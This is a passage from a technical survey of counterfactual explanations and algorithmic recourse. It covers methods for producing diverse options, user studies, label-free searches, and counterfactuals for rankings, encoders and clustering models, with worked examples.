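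In the loan example, the L1 search first returns (4, 2), which changes only income. With income fixed, the nearest answer is (3, 4). Fixing savings as well would leave nothing to change, so the method drops the restriction on savings, finds (3, 4) again and stops. The applicant gets two clearly different options. The method misses (3.5, 3), which would also be enough and might suit someone who can manage half a unit of income and one unit of savings, because fixing income after the first answer rules out every combination that includes a different raise.

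The method can also show that few alternatives exist, which Russell considers useful for the applicant to know. When Mothilal and colleagues ran it on a linear model for COMPAS, it never found more than four answers for any case. On the datasets they compared, DiCE gave more valid answers than Russell's method, and its answers were more varied. On two of those datasets, they were also closer to the original case. The difference in variety is unsurprising because Russell's rules do not aim to maximize it.

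### Searching for options that suit different people

The method of Yadav and colleagues drops spread as a goal and tries to lower the EMC. Since nobody knows the applicant's true costs, it invents a large number of plausible applicants, 1,000 in the main experiments. For each one it goes through these steps:

1. Pick a random selection of features that this person is able to change.
2. Draw random preferences among those features.
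3. Set a cost for every possible change. The cost depends on how many steps the change takes, such as from high school to bachelor's to master's, and on how far it moves the person up or down the population. The mix of the two is random, and changes to preferred features cost less.

Cost-Optimized Local Search (COLS) then looks for a set of options with a low EMC, the average minimum cost over these invented people. It starts with some set and makes variations of each option by changing two features at a time. It replaces an old option with a new one whenever that would lower the EMC. In the example at the start of this section, a set holding the income and mixed routes has an EMC of 1.75. If COLS finds the savings route, it swaps out the mixed route and the EMC falls to 1.5. The EMC can never rise during the search, but the final set may not be the best possible.

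Yadav and colleagues tested sets of ten options on census and COMPAS data with a neural network. They counted a new simulated user as satisfied if the easiest option for that user took less effort than a fixed limit. In the census data, COLS satisfied 72.6% of users. Actionable Recourse, an earlier method and the strongest competitor, satisfied 49.9%, and DiCE satisfied 2.5%.

DiCE's result is weak evidence against spread, because the ten answers it gave in this test hardly differed from each other. A better comparison used the same simple search with different goals:

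| Goal of the search | Users satisfied | Users with at least one option they could carry out | Spread (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few changed features | 10.1% | 29.0% | 42.7 |
| Small distance | 9.7% | 27.0% | 42.1 |
| Large spread | 0.0% | 7.6% | 53.3 |
| Low EMC | 49.8% | 59.1% | 37.8 |

The search for spread produced the most varied options but satisfied none of the simulated users, probably because its options changed 64% of the features on average, compared with about a third in the search for a low EMC. Each user could change only some features, so options that changed most features were usually impossible.

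The low-EMC search had a large advantage because the simulated users came from the same random process it had used to prepare its options, while the other searches had no information about costs. Yadav and colleagues report that their method still performed well when the two processes differed, for example when the search counted steps but the users cared about their position in the population. Real people may differ in ways that neither process includes. Still, the experiment gives good reason to doubt that varied options will automatically suit different people.

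Ten options may also be more than necessary. In a further test, sets of as few as three still served the simulated users well.

### Letting a language model propose the changes

A more recent approach uses a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to suggest the edits. *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse Under Fixed LLM Budgets* (Tabei, 2026) combines this with Monte Carlo tree search, a technique for choosing which of many branching possibilities to explore next. The method, ReCo-MCTS, is designed to find as many different valid options as possible with a limited number of requests to the language model.

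The refused applicant is the root of the tree. Every other node is a changed version of the case, and each round goes as follows:

1. Choose a node to work from.
2. Ask the language model for several edits to that version, usually five. The request includes recent suggestions and how they turned out.
3. Discard edits that break fixed rules, such as a change of birthplace.
4. Submit the remaining versions to the decision model and keep any that it approves.
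5. Give each version a reward and add it to the totals of all the nodes above it. The reward is higher for versions that are likely to be approved, close to the original, changed in few features and unlike the options already found.

In the loan example, the language model might suggest an income of 3.5. The application would still be refused, with a score of −1, but this version stays in the tree. The language model could later start from this version and suggest savings of 3, which brings the score to 0. The search can therefore reach the combined route that Russell's rules exclude.

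The choice of node in step 1 balances past success against neglect. The method picks the child with the highest value of

> W/N + c √(ln N_parent / N)

where W is the child's total reward, N is the number of visits to it, N_parent is the number of visits to the node above and c is about 1.41. Suppose the parent has had ten visits. One child has had six visits with an average reward of 0.5, and another has had two with an average of 0.4. Their values are about 1.38 and 1.92, so the search goes to the less successful child because it has explored that branch so little.

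Tabei ran ReCo-MCTS on 100 refused cases from each of four datasets, with 30 requests per case. Two options counted as the same if their categorical values matched and their numerical values fell in the same tenth of the data. ReCo-MCTS found an average of 75.2 options per case, and DiCE found 21.0. The version of DiCE used here samples at random instead of following gradients, and it was restarted until it had used 10,000 queries to the decision model.

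DiCE changed fewer features than ReCo-MCTS, about two per option compared with about four, and took one second per case compared with nearly four minutes. Its options were also more spread out on all four datasets. ReCo-MCTS needed far fewer queries to the decision model, about 127 per case, but DiCE made no requests to a language model, so the budgets are hard to compare. Limiting ReCo-MCTS's language model to one change per edit reduced the average to 52.5 options, with 2.8 changed features each.

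A count of 75 shows that the search is broad, but it is less clear what an applicant would do with 75 options. Someone would have to choose a few, which again requires judging what suits the applicant.

### Spread and distance

Options can be far apart only if at least some of them are far from the applicant. If two options are each at a distance of 1 from the applicant, they can be at most 2 apart, because the route between them through the applicant has length 2. For the same reason, the average distance between options in a larger set can't exceed twice their average distance from the applicant.

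*Recourse Bench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026), a software framework for comparing recourse methods, measured both quantities on German credit data, with each method allowed to return up to five options per case. The comparison included DiCE, COLS with the EMC objective, and two other methods: CEMSP, which treats the task as a set of logical constraints, and Diverse Dist., which searches existing cases that already have the desired outcome.

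| Model | Method | Valid options | Spread | Distance from applicant | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | CEMSP | 38.0% | 1.246 | 0.752 | 7 s |
| Linear | EMC-COLS | 97.6% | 0.868 | 0.811 | 94 s |
| Linear | DiCE | 100% | 0.794 | 1.023 | 341 s |
| Neural network | CEMSP | 74.0% | 0.919 | 0.928 | 7 s |
| Neural network | EMC-COLS | 97.6% | 0.883 | 0.799 | 119 s |
| Neural network | DiCE | 100% | 1.073 | 1.104 | 438 s |
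| Neural network | Diverse Dist. | 100% | 0.263 | 0.227 | 1 s |

Spread is the average L2 distance between valid options, and none of the sets contained duplicates. Each time is the total for all the test cases. There were at most 50 cases, so DiCE took an average of at least nearly nine seconds per case with the neural network. Ahmed and colleagues give no results for Diverse Dist. on the linear model.

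On the neural network, methods that produced more spread also required larger changes. DiCE ranked highest on both spread and distance, followed by CEMSP, EMC-COLS and Diverse Dist. An applicant who received DiCE's options would see greater variety but face changes almost five times as large as those from Diverse Dist. Relative to distance, however, Diverse Dist. produced the most spread, with a ratio of 1.16 compared with 0.97 for DiCE.

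The linear model is an exception to this pattern, because DiCE's options there were the farthest from the applicant but also the least spread out. CEMSP seems to do best on both distance and spread, but it found valid options for only 38% of cases. If those were the easier cases, its averages overstate its performance.

Across the four methods, more variety therefore does not always require more effort, since some sets offer less variety and require more effort than sets a different method can find. The measures of variety and effort also share a weakness with the single nearest counterfactual, because they depend on the choice of distance and ignore how hard a change would be for the person.

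### Options that could not exist

Searching for distant answers can also lead into regions with no real cases. In *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints*, Asael, Deutch and colleagues (2026) checked DiCE's answers against what database researchers call denial constraints, which are rules about combinations of values that should not occur. One such rule is that nobody under 17 has a doctorate. Other rules compare two records. For example, a home should not have more bedrooms and more bathrooms but a smaller floor area than another home of the same type.

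They wrote a few rules by hand and used a program to extract the rest from the data. They then used DiCE to generate five options for each of ten cases per dataset, and repeated this ten times. Every option broke at least one rule in a set of census data and a set of artificial tax records. So did 97.1% of the options for New York homes and 55.9% of those for a larger set of census data.

Strict rules may explain part of this. In one example from Asael and colleagues, a Manhattan flat of 679 square feet has one bedroom and one bathroom, and the model predicts a price below $1 million. DiCE's answer enlarges the flat to 1,750 square feet but keeps the same number of rooms. This breaks the floor-area rule because the data contains a 704-square-foot Brooklyn flat with three bedrooms and two bathrooms. Because of that one cramped flat, the rule treats every larger flat with one bedroom and one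 bathroom as unrealistic, although spacious ones do exist. On the smaller census dataset, the researchers also tried four methods designed to give plausible answers, and every answer from those methods broke rules. The results show that DiCE often produces combinations absent from the data, but not that nearly all of its options are impossible.

Asael and colleagues repair the options instead of discarding them. Their method moves each option to the nearest case that satisfies every rule, then runs the model on the result. If the model no longer gives the desired output, the repaired case becomes the starting point for another DiCE search. All the final options obey the rules. On the tax data and the smaller census data, they were less than 10% farther from the original than DiCE's options. On the New York homes data, they were over a third closer, because DiCE's had moved farther than necessary.

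The paper also reports little loss of diversity. On the smaller census dataset, for example, the determinant fell from 0.976 to 0.959. The determinant barely changes once options are far apart, so a small fall can hide a sizeable change in distance. For a set of just two options, the same fall would mean the distance between them shrank from about 5.5 to 3.9. The repaired sets are still varied, but they may have lost more diversity than the 1.7% drop suggests.

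Rules of this kind concern the population, not the individual. An option that gives a 40-year-old applicant a doctorate breaks none of them, but an applicant of that age with three children and no degree may still be unable to follow it.

### What people do with the options

Every extra option gives the applicant more to read. Ten options with twelve features each, as in Yadav and colleagues' census experiment, make a table of 120 entries. *Using LLMs for Explaining Sets of Counterfactual Examples to Final Users* proposes having a language model explain the set in words. The 2024 paper shows five DiCE answers for one person and says such sets offer useful paths "provided they are understood properly".

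Lenders also have a reason to keep sets of options short, because the options can reveal the approval rule. In the loan example, (4, 2) and (3, 4) both lie exactly on the boundary, so an applicant who knows that the model is linear can recover the entire rule by drawing a line through them. Models with more features can be reconstructed too, but this takes more options. A lender may fear that applicants will use the rule to look creditworthy without becoming any more likely to repay.

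Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, tested how well people can act on such advice. Participants played career counsellors for students who had failed to get an internship. Each student's CV showed zero to five stars in each of four skills. Participants could choose up to four courses, each worth one star, from a three-semester timetable. The student was struggling to pay rent, so they needed to be accepted as soon as possible. Participants earned a small bonus for each accepted student, and a larger one if the courses took less time.

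The hiring model had no information about the timetable. In some tasks the student could follow the advice within two semesters, but in others this took three, although different courses would have been enough after two. The three-semester tasks resemble the situation of a loan applicant who can't work the longer hours a counterfactual implies because of childcare duties.

Upadhyay and colleagues' main experiment, with results from 100 people, compared a single nearest counterfactual with reason codes, a ranked list of the three most important skills. Acceptance rates for the students were similar, at 78.5% of tasks with the counterfactual and 77.2% with the list. When the advice did not fit the timetable, successful plans took an average of 2.90 semesters with the counterfactual and 2.47 with the list. Most participants copied the counterfactual even when it was slow, while those given the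 list had to work out their own plan. Even so, 74% preferred the counterfactual.

A later experiment with 102 people compared the list with two counterfactuals side by side. This time the acceptance rates differed clearly, at 88.1% with the two counterfactuals and 72.3% with the list. The time to acceptance depended on whether the options fitted the timetable:

| Fit with the timetable | Two counterfactuals | Reason codes |
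|---|---|---|
| Both options take two semesters | 2.00 semesters | 2.01 semesters |
| One takes two, the other three | 2.13 semesters | 2.34 semesters |
| Both take three | 2.95 semesters | 2.36 semesters |

Most participants found and used the option that suited the student when one of the two did. Having two options was little help when neither suited the student, and some participants wrote that they saw no choice but to follow one of them. This matches the EMC's logic that a set is only as good as its best option for the person concerned.

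The times cover only accepted students. Participants with the list had more students rejected under all three kinds of timetable, so some of their speed may have come from taking risks. The experiment also does not measure how much the second counterfactual added, because Upadhyay and colleagues tested one counterfactual against the list and two against the list, but did not compare one with two directly. The rise from 78.5% to 88.1% is encouraging, but it comes from different participants and partly different timetables. A test with one, two or five options on the same tasks would give clearer evidence.

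Yadav and colleagues also asked annotators to imagine being each of 100 simulated census users, given the user's details and preferences. The annotators preferred the recourse from COLS for 57% of the users and that from Actionable Recourse for 25%, with no preference for the rest. They judged 60% of the COLS recommendations reasonable, compared with 33% of those from Actionable Recourse. This supports taking preferences into account when choosing options, but the preferences were still invented. The comparison also doesn't test whether a set of options helps more than a single answer.

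Another study, *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (2021) by Singh, Dourish and colleagues, varied how much guidance came with a single option. In it, 54 people acted as loan officers and, for each of fifteen loan decisions, ranked three explanations to send to the customer. One explanation gave only the counterfactual, such as an income above $42,000 instead of the current $30,000. Another added a specific action, such as finding a second job, and the third added a general kind of action. Participants put the version with a specific action first in 49% of the 810 rankings, the general version in 26% and the counterfactual alone in 25%.

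All three versions contained the same single counterfactual, so the participants never chose between different targets. They also judged what to tell somebody else, and nobody had to carry out the advice. The study does suggest offering choice in another way, by giving people several ways to reach the same target. A promotion, a new job and a second job could each bring a higher income, but a list of counterfactuals does not include these options.

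Participants did not always welcome more detailed advice. For the customer who needed a higher income, several found it condescending to suggest a better job, and this was one of the scenarios in which the bare counterfactual did best. One participant objected that the suggestions ignored the customer's personal situation and that he might be unable to earn more.

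## Where a tool needs labels, and what is lost without them

Every search described so far has had an approval to aim for. Some systems make no such decision, and some auditors hold thousands of cases without knowing how any of them turned out. People may call either situation a lack of labels, but the two cause different problems. "This tool needs labels" can mean any of four things:

- The search needs a decision to flip, such as "refuse" to "approve".
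- The search needs example cases sorted by category, so that it can pick one the model approves.
- The search needs ground-truth labels, for instance whether each past borrower repaid.
- The person using the tool needs ground-truth labels to judge whether the original decision was right.

No counterfactual can show whether a decision was right. The statement "You would have been approved with an income of 4" can be true whether the applicant would have repaid the loan or defaulted.

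### Letting the model do the labelling

The method of Wachter and colleagues needs only a model, a target and a distance measure. It uses other cases only to work out how widely each feature varies, which doesn't require labels.

A tool that looks up existing cases, such as the What-If Tool, can use the model's output to categorize them. An auditor who has 10,000 old application forms and no record of who repaid can run them all through the bank's model and sort them by its output.

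FACE, short for Feasible and Actionable Counterfactual Explanations, works on cases sorted in this way. Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, objected that there may be no realistic route even to a plausible counterfactual. For example, a low-skilled mortgage applicant may be unable to double their salary without first learning new skills. FACE therefore looks for a chain of existing cases that leads from the applicant to an approval:

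1. Connect all pairs of cases that are close together, except where the step would be impossible, such as a change of sex.
2. Give each connection a length, which is the distance between the two cases multiplied by a penalty. The penalty is higher where cases are rare.
3. Run the model on every case. Keep as targets the cases that it approves with enough confidence and that have enough similar cases around them.
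4. Find the shortest route from the applicant to a target.

In the experiments, the penalty was the negative logarithm of the estimated density of cases at the step's midpoint. A density of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69 and a density of 0.05 gives 3.0, so a step through the emptier region counts as more than four times as long.

In their tests of FACE on artificial data, Poyiadzi and colleagues required the model to be at least 75% confident in its prediction for a target. They worry that an applicant who only just qualifies may get the loan and then default. The threshold is a sensible precaution, but a model can be confident and wrong, and FACE doesn't check its targets against records of who repaid.

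LocalFACE, a later variant of FACE, also searches without ground-truth labels. Small, Clark and colleagues designed it, in *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (2023), because FACE needs access to the whole dataset, whereas LocalFACE uses only the model's score and the cases near its current position. They applied it to a model that predicts whether intensive-care patients are ready for discharge. The model was trained on ground-truth labels, since its "ready" examples were patients who left hospital alive and did not return to intensive care. Because the search did not use those labels, it can lead to a state that the model classifies as ready even if patients in that state did badly.

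### Keeping only correctly classified cases

NICE, or Nearest Instance Counterfactual Explanations, does use ground truth. Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2022), in *NICE*, describe these steps:

1. From the training data, keep the cases that the model puts in the other category and that really belong there.
2. Find the one nearest to the applicant.
3. Copy its values into the applicant's profile one feature at a time, starting with the feature that helps most.
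4. Stop as soon as the model's decision changes.

The search always finds an answer if at least one case passes step 1, because copying every feature reproduces that case. Versions differ in how they measure which change helps most. One uses only the gain in the model's score, another uses the gain per unit of distance, and a third also accounts for plausibility. The basic version stops at step 2 and returns the existing case.

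To illustrate the ground-truth check, suppose the three approved applicants in the bank's files, at (4, 3), (3, 5) and (6, 1), all repaid their loans. The nearest to the refused applicant at (3, 2) is (4, 3). Copying that applicant's savings gives (3, 3), which scores −1, while copying their income gives (4, 2), which scores 0. NICE returns (4, 2), which means one more unit of income.

Now suppose the borrower at (4, 3) defaulted. NICE discards that case, and the next nearest is the borrower at (3, 5). That borrower has the same income as the applicant, so NICE can copy only the savings. The advice becomes three more units of savings, although the model and the applicant are unchanged.

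Brughmans and colleagues give two reasons for using only training cases that the model classified correctly. The model's predictions are arguably better justified around such a case, and a different model trained on the same data is more likely to agree about it. They note that the What-If Tool, which is otherwise almost identical to the basic version of NICE, uses all training cases, including misclassified ones.

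A user without labels can drop the check and still get valid counterfactuals, but loses some protection against telling an applicant to resemble a borrower whom the bank should have refused. A bank may lack labels for some of its own recent files. It knows whether the people it lent to repaid, but not whether those it refused would have, so NICE could not use recent refusals to explain an approval.

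Other methods use groups of cases to guide the search. *Causality-based Counterfactual Explanation for Classification Models* (2021) compresses cases with a neural network and steers the search towards the average of nearby cases in the target category. Those categories could also come from the model's own decisions.

Some methods train a generator, a program that learns from data to produce new cases. *FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) uses one that combines limits set by experts with limits inferred from the dataset. The generator in *Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders* (2025) also takes the category as an input, so its training cases need labels.

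*Counterfactual Training* (2026) uses recorded labels more directly, because it aims to train a model whose counterfactuals are plausible. It pairs each counterfactual with a training case whose recorded label is the target category. This pairing needs no extra labels, because supervised training already requires them.

A counterfactual search can therefore use unlabelled data if there is a classifier to run on it. If the system outputs only a score, a ranking or a list of numbers, the search has no target, and ground-truth labels alone do not provide one.

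### Scores and rankings

A score is the easiest of these outputs to handle, because the user can choose a target value. *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) includes such a target in its version of the penalty formula. Suppose the bank's model reported only its score and a loan officer made the decision. Reaching a target of 0 would take one more unit of income and reaching a target of 2 would take two, but nothing in the model determines which target is right.

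A badly chosen target can also miss the outcome that matters. Recommendation systems usually score every item and show each user the top few. In *Plausible Counterfactual Explanations of Recommendations* (2025), Černý, Němeček and colleagues looked for the smallest reduction in a user's past activity that would remove an item from the list. They compared two targets on book, business and film ratings. The first required the item's score to fall to that of the last item on the original list, and the second required enough other items to score at least as high as the item being removed.

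With the score target, about 30% of the counterfactuals left the item on the list. Removing a film from someone's history can lower the scores of many other films, so the order of the films may stay the same. The target based on position avoids this, but the analyst still has to choose the length of the list. *From Top-1 to Top-K* (2026), a benchmark of such methods, found in one set of tests that counterfactuals were easier to find for items lower on a list of five.

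Another way to define a change is to compare two items. *Comparative Explanations via Counterfactual Reasoning in Recommendations* (2025) takes a recommended item and a lower-ranked one, and swaps some of their features until their order reverses. *Why This, Not That?* (2026) searches for the smallest change to the user's profile that would reverse the order. The explanation depends on which item the analyst picked for comparison.

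*Local Stability of Rankings* (Campbell and Moskovitch, 2026) measures how easily an item moves up or down a ranking. The analyst chooses a number of places, k, and the range of changes to the item's data that could reasonably occur. A change is in the stable zone if it moves the item at most k places and so does every change that is no larger in any feature. Local stability is the share of the reasonable range in this zone, and it is 1 if no reasonable change moves the item more than k places.

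In their invented ranking of computer science departments, Lakefront University is first, with 44 publications in artificial intelligence and 36 in systems. Suppose that only the systems figure can change, by up to four in either direction, and that fractions are possible because universities share credit for joint papers. Their scoring formula then gives these results:

| k | Smallest loss that moves Lakefront more than k places | Local stability |
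|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 publications, to second place | 0.42 |
| 1 | 3.3 publications, to third place | 0.83 |
| 2 | 17 publications, to fourth place | 1 |

Each loss in the middle column is a counterfactual that needs no label. But Lakefront's position can look shaky or secure depending on k. The method needs only black-box access to the ranking, though it handles only numerical features and assumes that the other items stay the same. The exact stable zone is generally impractical to compute, so Campbell and Moskovitch estimate it from random changes.

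They also fitted a model to a sports website's ranking of 100 basketball players, using five season totals such as points and rebounds. Nikola Jokić came first, with a local stability of only 0.02 for k = 0. He scored 2,085 points that season, but changing that total by about ten and his other totals by about three or less was enough to put him second. Joel Embiid's position was unstable for every k they tried. He had played only 39 games, and they suspect that the model had overfitted, learning a quirk of his record instead of a general pattern. These results describe the fitted model, and the website's own method might behave differently.

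### Vectors

Encoders are models that turn each case into a vector, a list of numbers that other programs can use, for example to find similar images. Many encoders learn from unlabelled data.

*Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) addresses feature importance for models trained without labels. Standard attribution methods score each feature by its contribution to one output number, so someone has to choose which number to explain. The choice is easy for a model that predicts a cancer patient's risk of death with and without treatment, because both outputs have a clear meaning. It is harder for an encoder, because the individual numbers in its output vector usually have no clear meaning.

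Their solution is to use all the numbers, giving more weight to the larger ones. For attribution methods whose scores add up in a simple way, this is the same as explaining a single function:

> g(x′) = f(x) · f(x′)

Here f(x) is the vector for the original case, f(x′) is the vector for a changed case, and the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. An ordinary attribution method can then treat g as a model with one output.

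Suppose an encoder turns income and savings into the vector (I + S, I − S). The applicant at (3, 2) gets the vector (5, 1), so

> g(x′) = 5(I′ + S′) + 1(I′ − S′) = 6I′ + 4S′

For the applicant's own values, g is 26. Compared with a baseline case that has no income or savings, income contributes 18 and savings contribute 8. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that with many standard methods such scores add up to the squared length of the original vector minus a constant for the baseline. Here the squared length is 5² + 1² = 26. The scores depend on the baseline. Compared with a customer at (2, 2), for whom g is 20, income contributes all 6 points of the difference and savings contribute nothing.

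These are importance scores, not counterfactuals, because no decision changes at any particular value of g. An analyst can add a threshold at which the vector counts as different. If g must fall to 20, reducing income by one unit is enough, but if it must fall to 14, income has to drop by two units. Both answers are correct for their thresholds, and the encoder provides no basis for choosing between the thresholds.

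The function g is also an odd measure of similarity to put a threshold on, because another customer can score as more similar to the applicant than the applicant does. For example, a customer at (6, 4), with twice the applicant's income and savings, has a g of 52, which is higher than the applicant's own.

Reference cases can give the question a clearer meaning. Suppose the bank uses the vectors to match each applicant with the most similar past customer, measured by L2 distance. Customer A is at (3, 3), with the vector (6, 0), and customer B is at (5, 2), with the vector (7, 3). The applicant's vector, (5, 1), is closer to A's. If their income rises by 0.75, the vector becomes (5.75, 1.75), which is equally far from both, and any further rise makes B the match. "With slightly over 0.75 more income, you would have been matched with B" is a proper counterfactual that requires a matching rule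 and two customers to compare, but no ground-truth labels.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, brought reference cases into label-free attribution. They objected that similarity to the original case may mean little to a person. Their method, COCOA, uses a group of cases of interest, called the corpus, and a contrasting group, called the foil. It explains the case's average similarity to the corpus minus its average similarity to the foil. Similarity here depends only on the directions of the vectors, not their lengths.

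To test the importance scores, they started from a blurred image, restored the most important pixels first and tracked how strongly a classifier assigned the image to the corpus's category. The table gives the average strength for one standard attribution method, Integrated Gradients, with images from the same category as the corpus:

| Images | Training of the encoder | Similarity to the original case | COCOA |
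|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | Without labels | 0.362 | 0.422 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Without labels | 0.403 | 0.386 |
| Bone and joint X-rays | With labels | 0.631 | 0.807 |

COCOA's largest gain came on the X-rays, where the encoder was part of a classifier that had already learned to separate normal from abnormal images. Results were mixed for the two encoders trained without labels. Someone also has to pick a meaningful corpus for COCOA, which usually means knowing the category of a few cases. Lin and colleagues report that even one case can work well and that using more than about 20 adds little.

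COCOA still produces importance scores. A counterfactual search could look for the point where a case becomes more similar to the foil than to the corpus, but that point again depends on which cases the analyst put in each group.

*CI-JEPA* (2026), a more recent paper on encoders, also uses changed inputs without a decision to flip. It applies a chosen change to an image, encodes both versions and trains a network to predict how the image's vector moves. This shows what a given change does to the vector, whereas a counterfactual explanation starts from a desired result and finds the change that produces it.

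An analyst with some labelled cases can create a decision by training a small classifier on the vectors. Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, tested how much the results depend on that classifier. They left each encoder unchanged and trained several linear classifiers on its vectors, varying only the random starting values. They then measured how often a search could change the classifier's decision without moving the vector more than a fixed distance.

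For one pair of encoders applied to film posters and plot summaries, the classifiers' accuracy differed by at most 2 percentage points, but the search's success rate differed by up to 59 points. For one encoder of film reviews, the success rate varied by 33 points with no visible difference in accuracy. For one encoder of chest X-rays, it varied by only 6 points. An auditor who trains only one classifier could therefore mistake a quirk of that classifier for a property of the encoder.

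These searches also change the vector, not the original input. Gemou and colleagues retrieved the nearest real examples to show roughly where each search had ended, but they stress that these examples are not counterfactuals. To get one, the analyst would have to find an image or text that the encoder turns into the new vector, and a realistic one may not exist.

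## Counterfactuals for clusters and outliers

Clustering algorithms and outlier detectors are trained without labels, but they give a counterfactual search a clearer target than an encoder does. A clustering algorithm groups similar cases, so the desired output y′ in the optimisation problem can be "a member of group B". An outlier detector scores how unusual each case is, so y′ can be "a score below the threshold".

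### Moving a case to another group

k-means, one of the most widely used clustering algorithms, represents each group by its centre, the average of its members. The analyst chooses the number of groups, k, and the algorithm picks k cases at random as the first centres. It then assigns every case to the nearest centre, recalculates the averages, and repeats both steps until the groups settle.

Suppose a shop groups its customers by how much they spend and how often they visit, in that order. Ordinary customers have their centre at a = (0, 0), and big spenders have theirs at b = (4, 0). A customer at x = (1, 1) belongs to the ordinary group. Vardakas, Pitoura and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for k-Means and Gaussian Clustering*, give a formula for the smallest change that would move such a case to the other group. The border between two groups consists of the points equally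 far from both centres:

> ‖x′ − a‖² = ‖x′ − b‖²

This is a straight line, so the shortest route to it meets it at a right angle, as with the linear models discussed earlier. That direction is b − a, which means that x′ = x + t(b − a) for some number t. After substituting this into the condition and expanding both sides, the terms in t² cancel and leave

> ‖x − b‖² − ‖x − a‖² = 2t‖b − a‖²

Solving for t gives the full formula:

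> x′ = x + [(‖x − b‖² − ‖x − a‖²) / (2‖b − a‖²)](b − a)

For the customer, ‖x − b‖² is 9 + 1 = 10, ‖x − a‖² is 2 and ‖b − a‖² is 16. So t is 8/32 = 1/4. This makes x′ equal to (1, 1) + (1/4)(4, 0) = (2, 1), so the customer reaches the border by spending one more unit.

The user can also hold some features fixed, and the formula then uses only the others. This can leave no possible answer. If this customer's spending could not change, no number of visits would move them to the other cluster, because the two centres differ only in spending.

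A case exactly on the border is not a convincing member of either group. Vardakas and colleagues therefore add a plausibility factor, ε, which moves the answer a further (ε/2)(b − a) into the target group. With ε = 0.5, the customer ends up at (3, 1). They illustrate this with small images of handwritten digits, grouped by k-means without using the labels. At ε = 0, the counterfactual for a zero was a blend of a zero and a two, and as ε rose, it became a recognisable two.

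### A third group gets in the way

Suppose the shop also has a group of frequent visitors, centred at (2, 3). The customer at (1, 1) still belongs to the ordinary group. But the point (2, 1) has a squared distance of 5 from both a and b and only 4 from the new centre, so a customer who followed the formula would join the frequent visitors instead of the big spenders.

In *Counterfactuals for Feature-Weighted Clustering*, Fawley and Cordeiro de Amorim (2026) tested the formula for pairs of groups in over 26 million comparisons on ten datasets. It reached the intended group in 80.6% of them. One large health dataset supplied most of the comparisons, but the average across datasets was similar, at 83.3%. The formula never failed on the three datasets with only two groups, where no third group can interfere. On student records sorted into five groups, it failed 31% of the time.

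Their remedy is to compare the target centre with every other centre:

> minimise ‖x′ − x‖², subject to ‖x′ − b‖² ≤ ‖x′ − m‖² for every other centre m

The squares of x′ cancel in each condition, so the conditions are all linear and standard software can solve the problem. In the example, the answer is about (2, 0.83), where all three groups meet. The customer has to spend one unit more and visit slightly less often. A plausibility factor just above 0.125 would also have kept the customer out of the frequent visitors' group, but with a total change of 1.25 instead of 1.01.

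Artelt, Schulz and Hammer (2022), in *Why Here and Not There?*, had already used the same conditions for self-organising maps, which also assign each case to the nearest of several reference points. The simpler formula still works if the user doesn't mind which group the case joins. Vardakas and colleagues suggest computing an answer for every possible target group and keeping the closest. With no plausibility factor, no third group can lie between the case and that answer, because the border with that group would have been closer.

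These answers are rarely sparse. The pairwise formula changes every feature in which the two centres differ, and the least-cost answers of Fawley and Cordeiro de Amorim changed more than 99% of the features. Fawley and Cordeiro de Amorim therefore offer a second search that starts with the most important feature and adds others only until it finds an answer. On breast cancer data with 30 features, this search needed to change about four on average.

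### Groups of different shapes

Gaussian clustering lets groups differ in spread and shape. Each group has a bell-shaped density p, which is highest at its centre, and a weight π, usually its share of the cases. A case belongs to the group with the largest π·p at that point. For a case in group s and a target group t, Vardakas and colleagues look for the nearest x′ such that

> π_t p_t(x′) = (1 + ε) π_s p_s(x′)

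With ε = 0 this is the border, which is now usually curved, and a larger ε requires the target group to win by a wider margin. No simple formula exists for the answer, but when every feature may change, it must have the form

> x′ = (I − λD)⁻¹(x − λd), where D = S_t⁻¹ − S_s⁻¹ and d = S_t⁻¹m_t − S_s⁻¹m_s

Here m is a group's centre, S is a table that describes its spread, and I is the identity matrix. Substituting x′ into the condition leaves an equation whose only unknown is λ, and a computer can solve it numerically. The equation may have one solution, several or none, depending on the shapes of the groups.

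This kind of plausibility factor can make a counterfactual less plausible. For example, suppose there is one feature and two groups of equal weight. The case's own group has its centre at 0 and a variance of 1, and the target group has its centre at 4 and a variance of 4. The target group's density is higher above 1.66 and also below −4.33, because the narrower group's density falls off faster. For a case at −3, the nearest counterfactual is therefore the border at −4.33, which is even farther from the target group's centre. Setting ε to 1 moves it to −4.62, which is less plausible still. The general definition in the same paper includes a minimum density for the target group, which would rule out such answers, but the formulas for Gaussian groups use only the density ratio.

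Vardakas and colleagues compared their method with DiCE and with a search guided by typical cases, giving both a classifier with exactly the same border. Their method's answers were closest in all the tests, though on the simplest datasets the difference was often not significant. The k-means formula gives the exact minimum for two groups, so no competitor could have beaten it there, and the difference in speed is more informative. Their method took under a thousandth of a second per case, DiCE took up to 0.7 seconds, and the search guided by typical cases took between about one and twelve minutes. DiCE also failed completely in one test on wine data with seven of the 13 features fixed.

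### When the model returns only a group's name

Formulas like these require access to the group centres. With black-box access, a search can only submit changed cases and read the name of the group each one falls into. BayCon, a tool designed for classifiers, works this way. It tries out changed inputs and uses the results to predict where better ones might lie. It rates a candidate by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1:

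> F = S_f · S_x · S_y

S_f is the share of features left unchanged, S_x is the similarity to the original case, and S_y is how well the output matches the target. If the model returns only a group name, S_y is 1 for the target group and 0 for any other, however close the candidate came. S_y then can't guide the search toward the target, so the search reaches it only by chance.

Spagnol, Sokol and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Clustering Models*, replace this with a soft score that rises as a candidate gets closer to the target group. For k-means it is

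> S_y = 1 − (distance to the target's centre − min) / (max − min)

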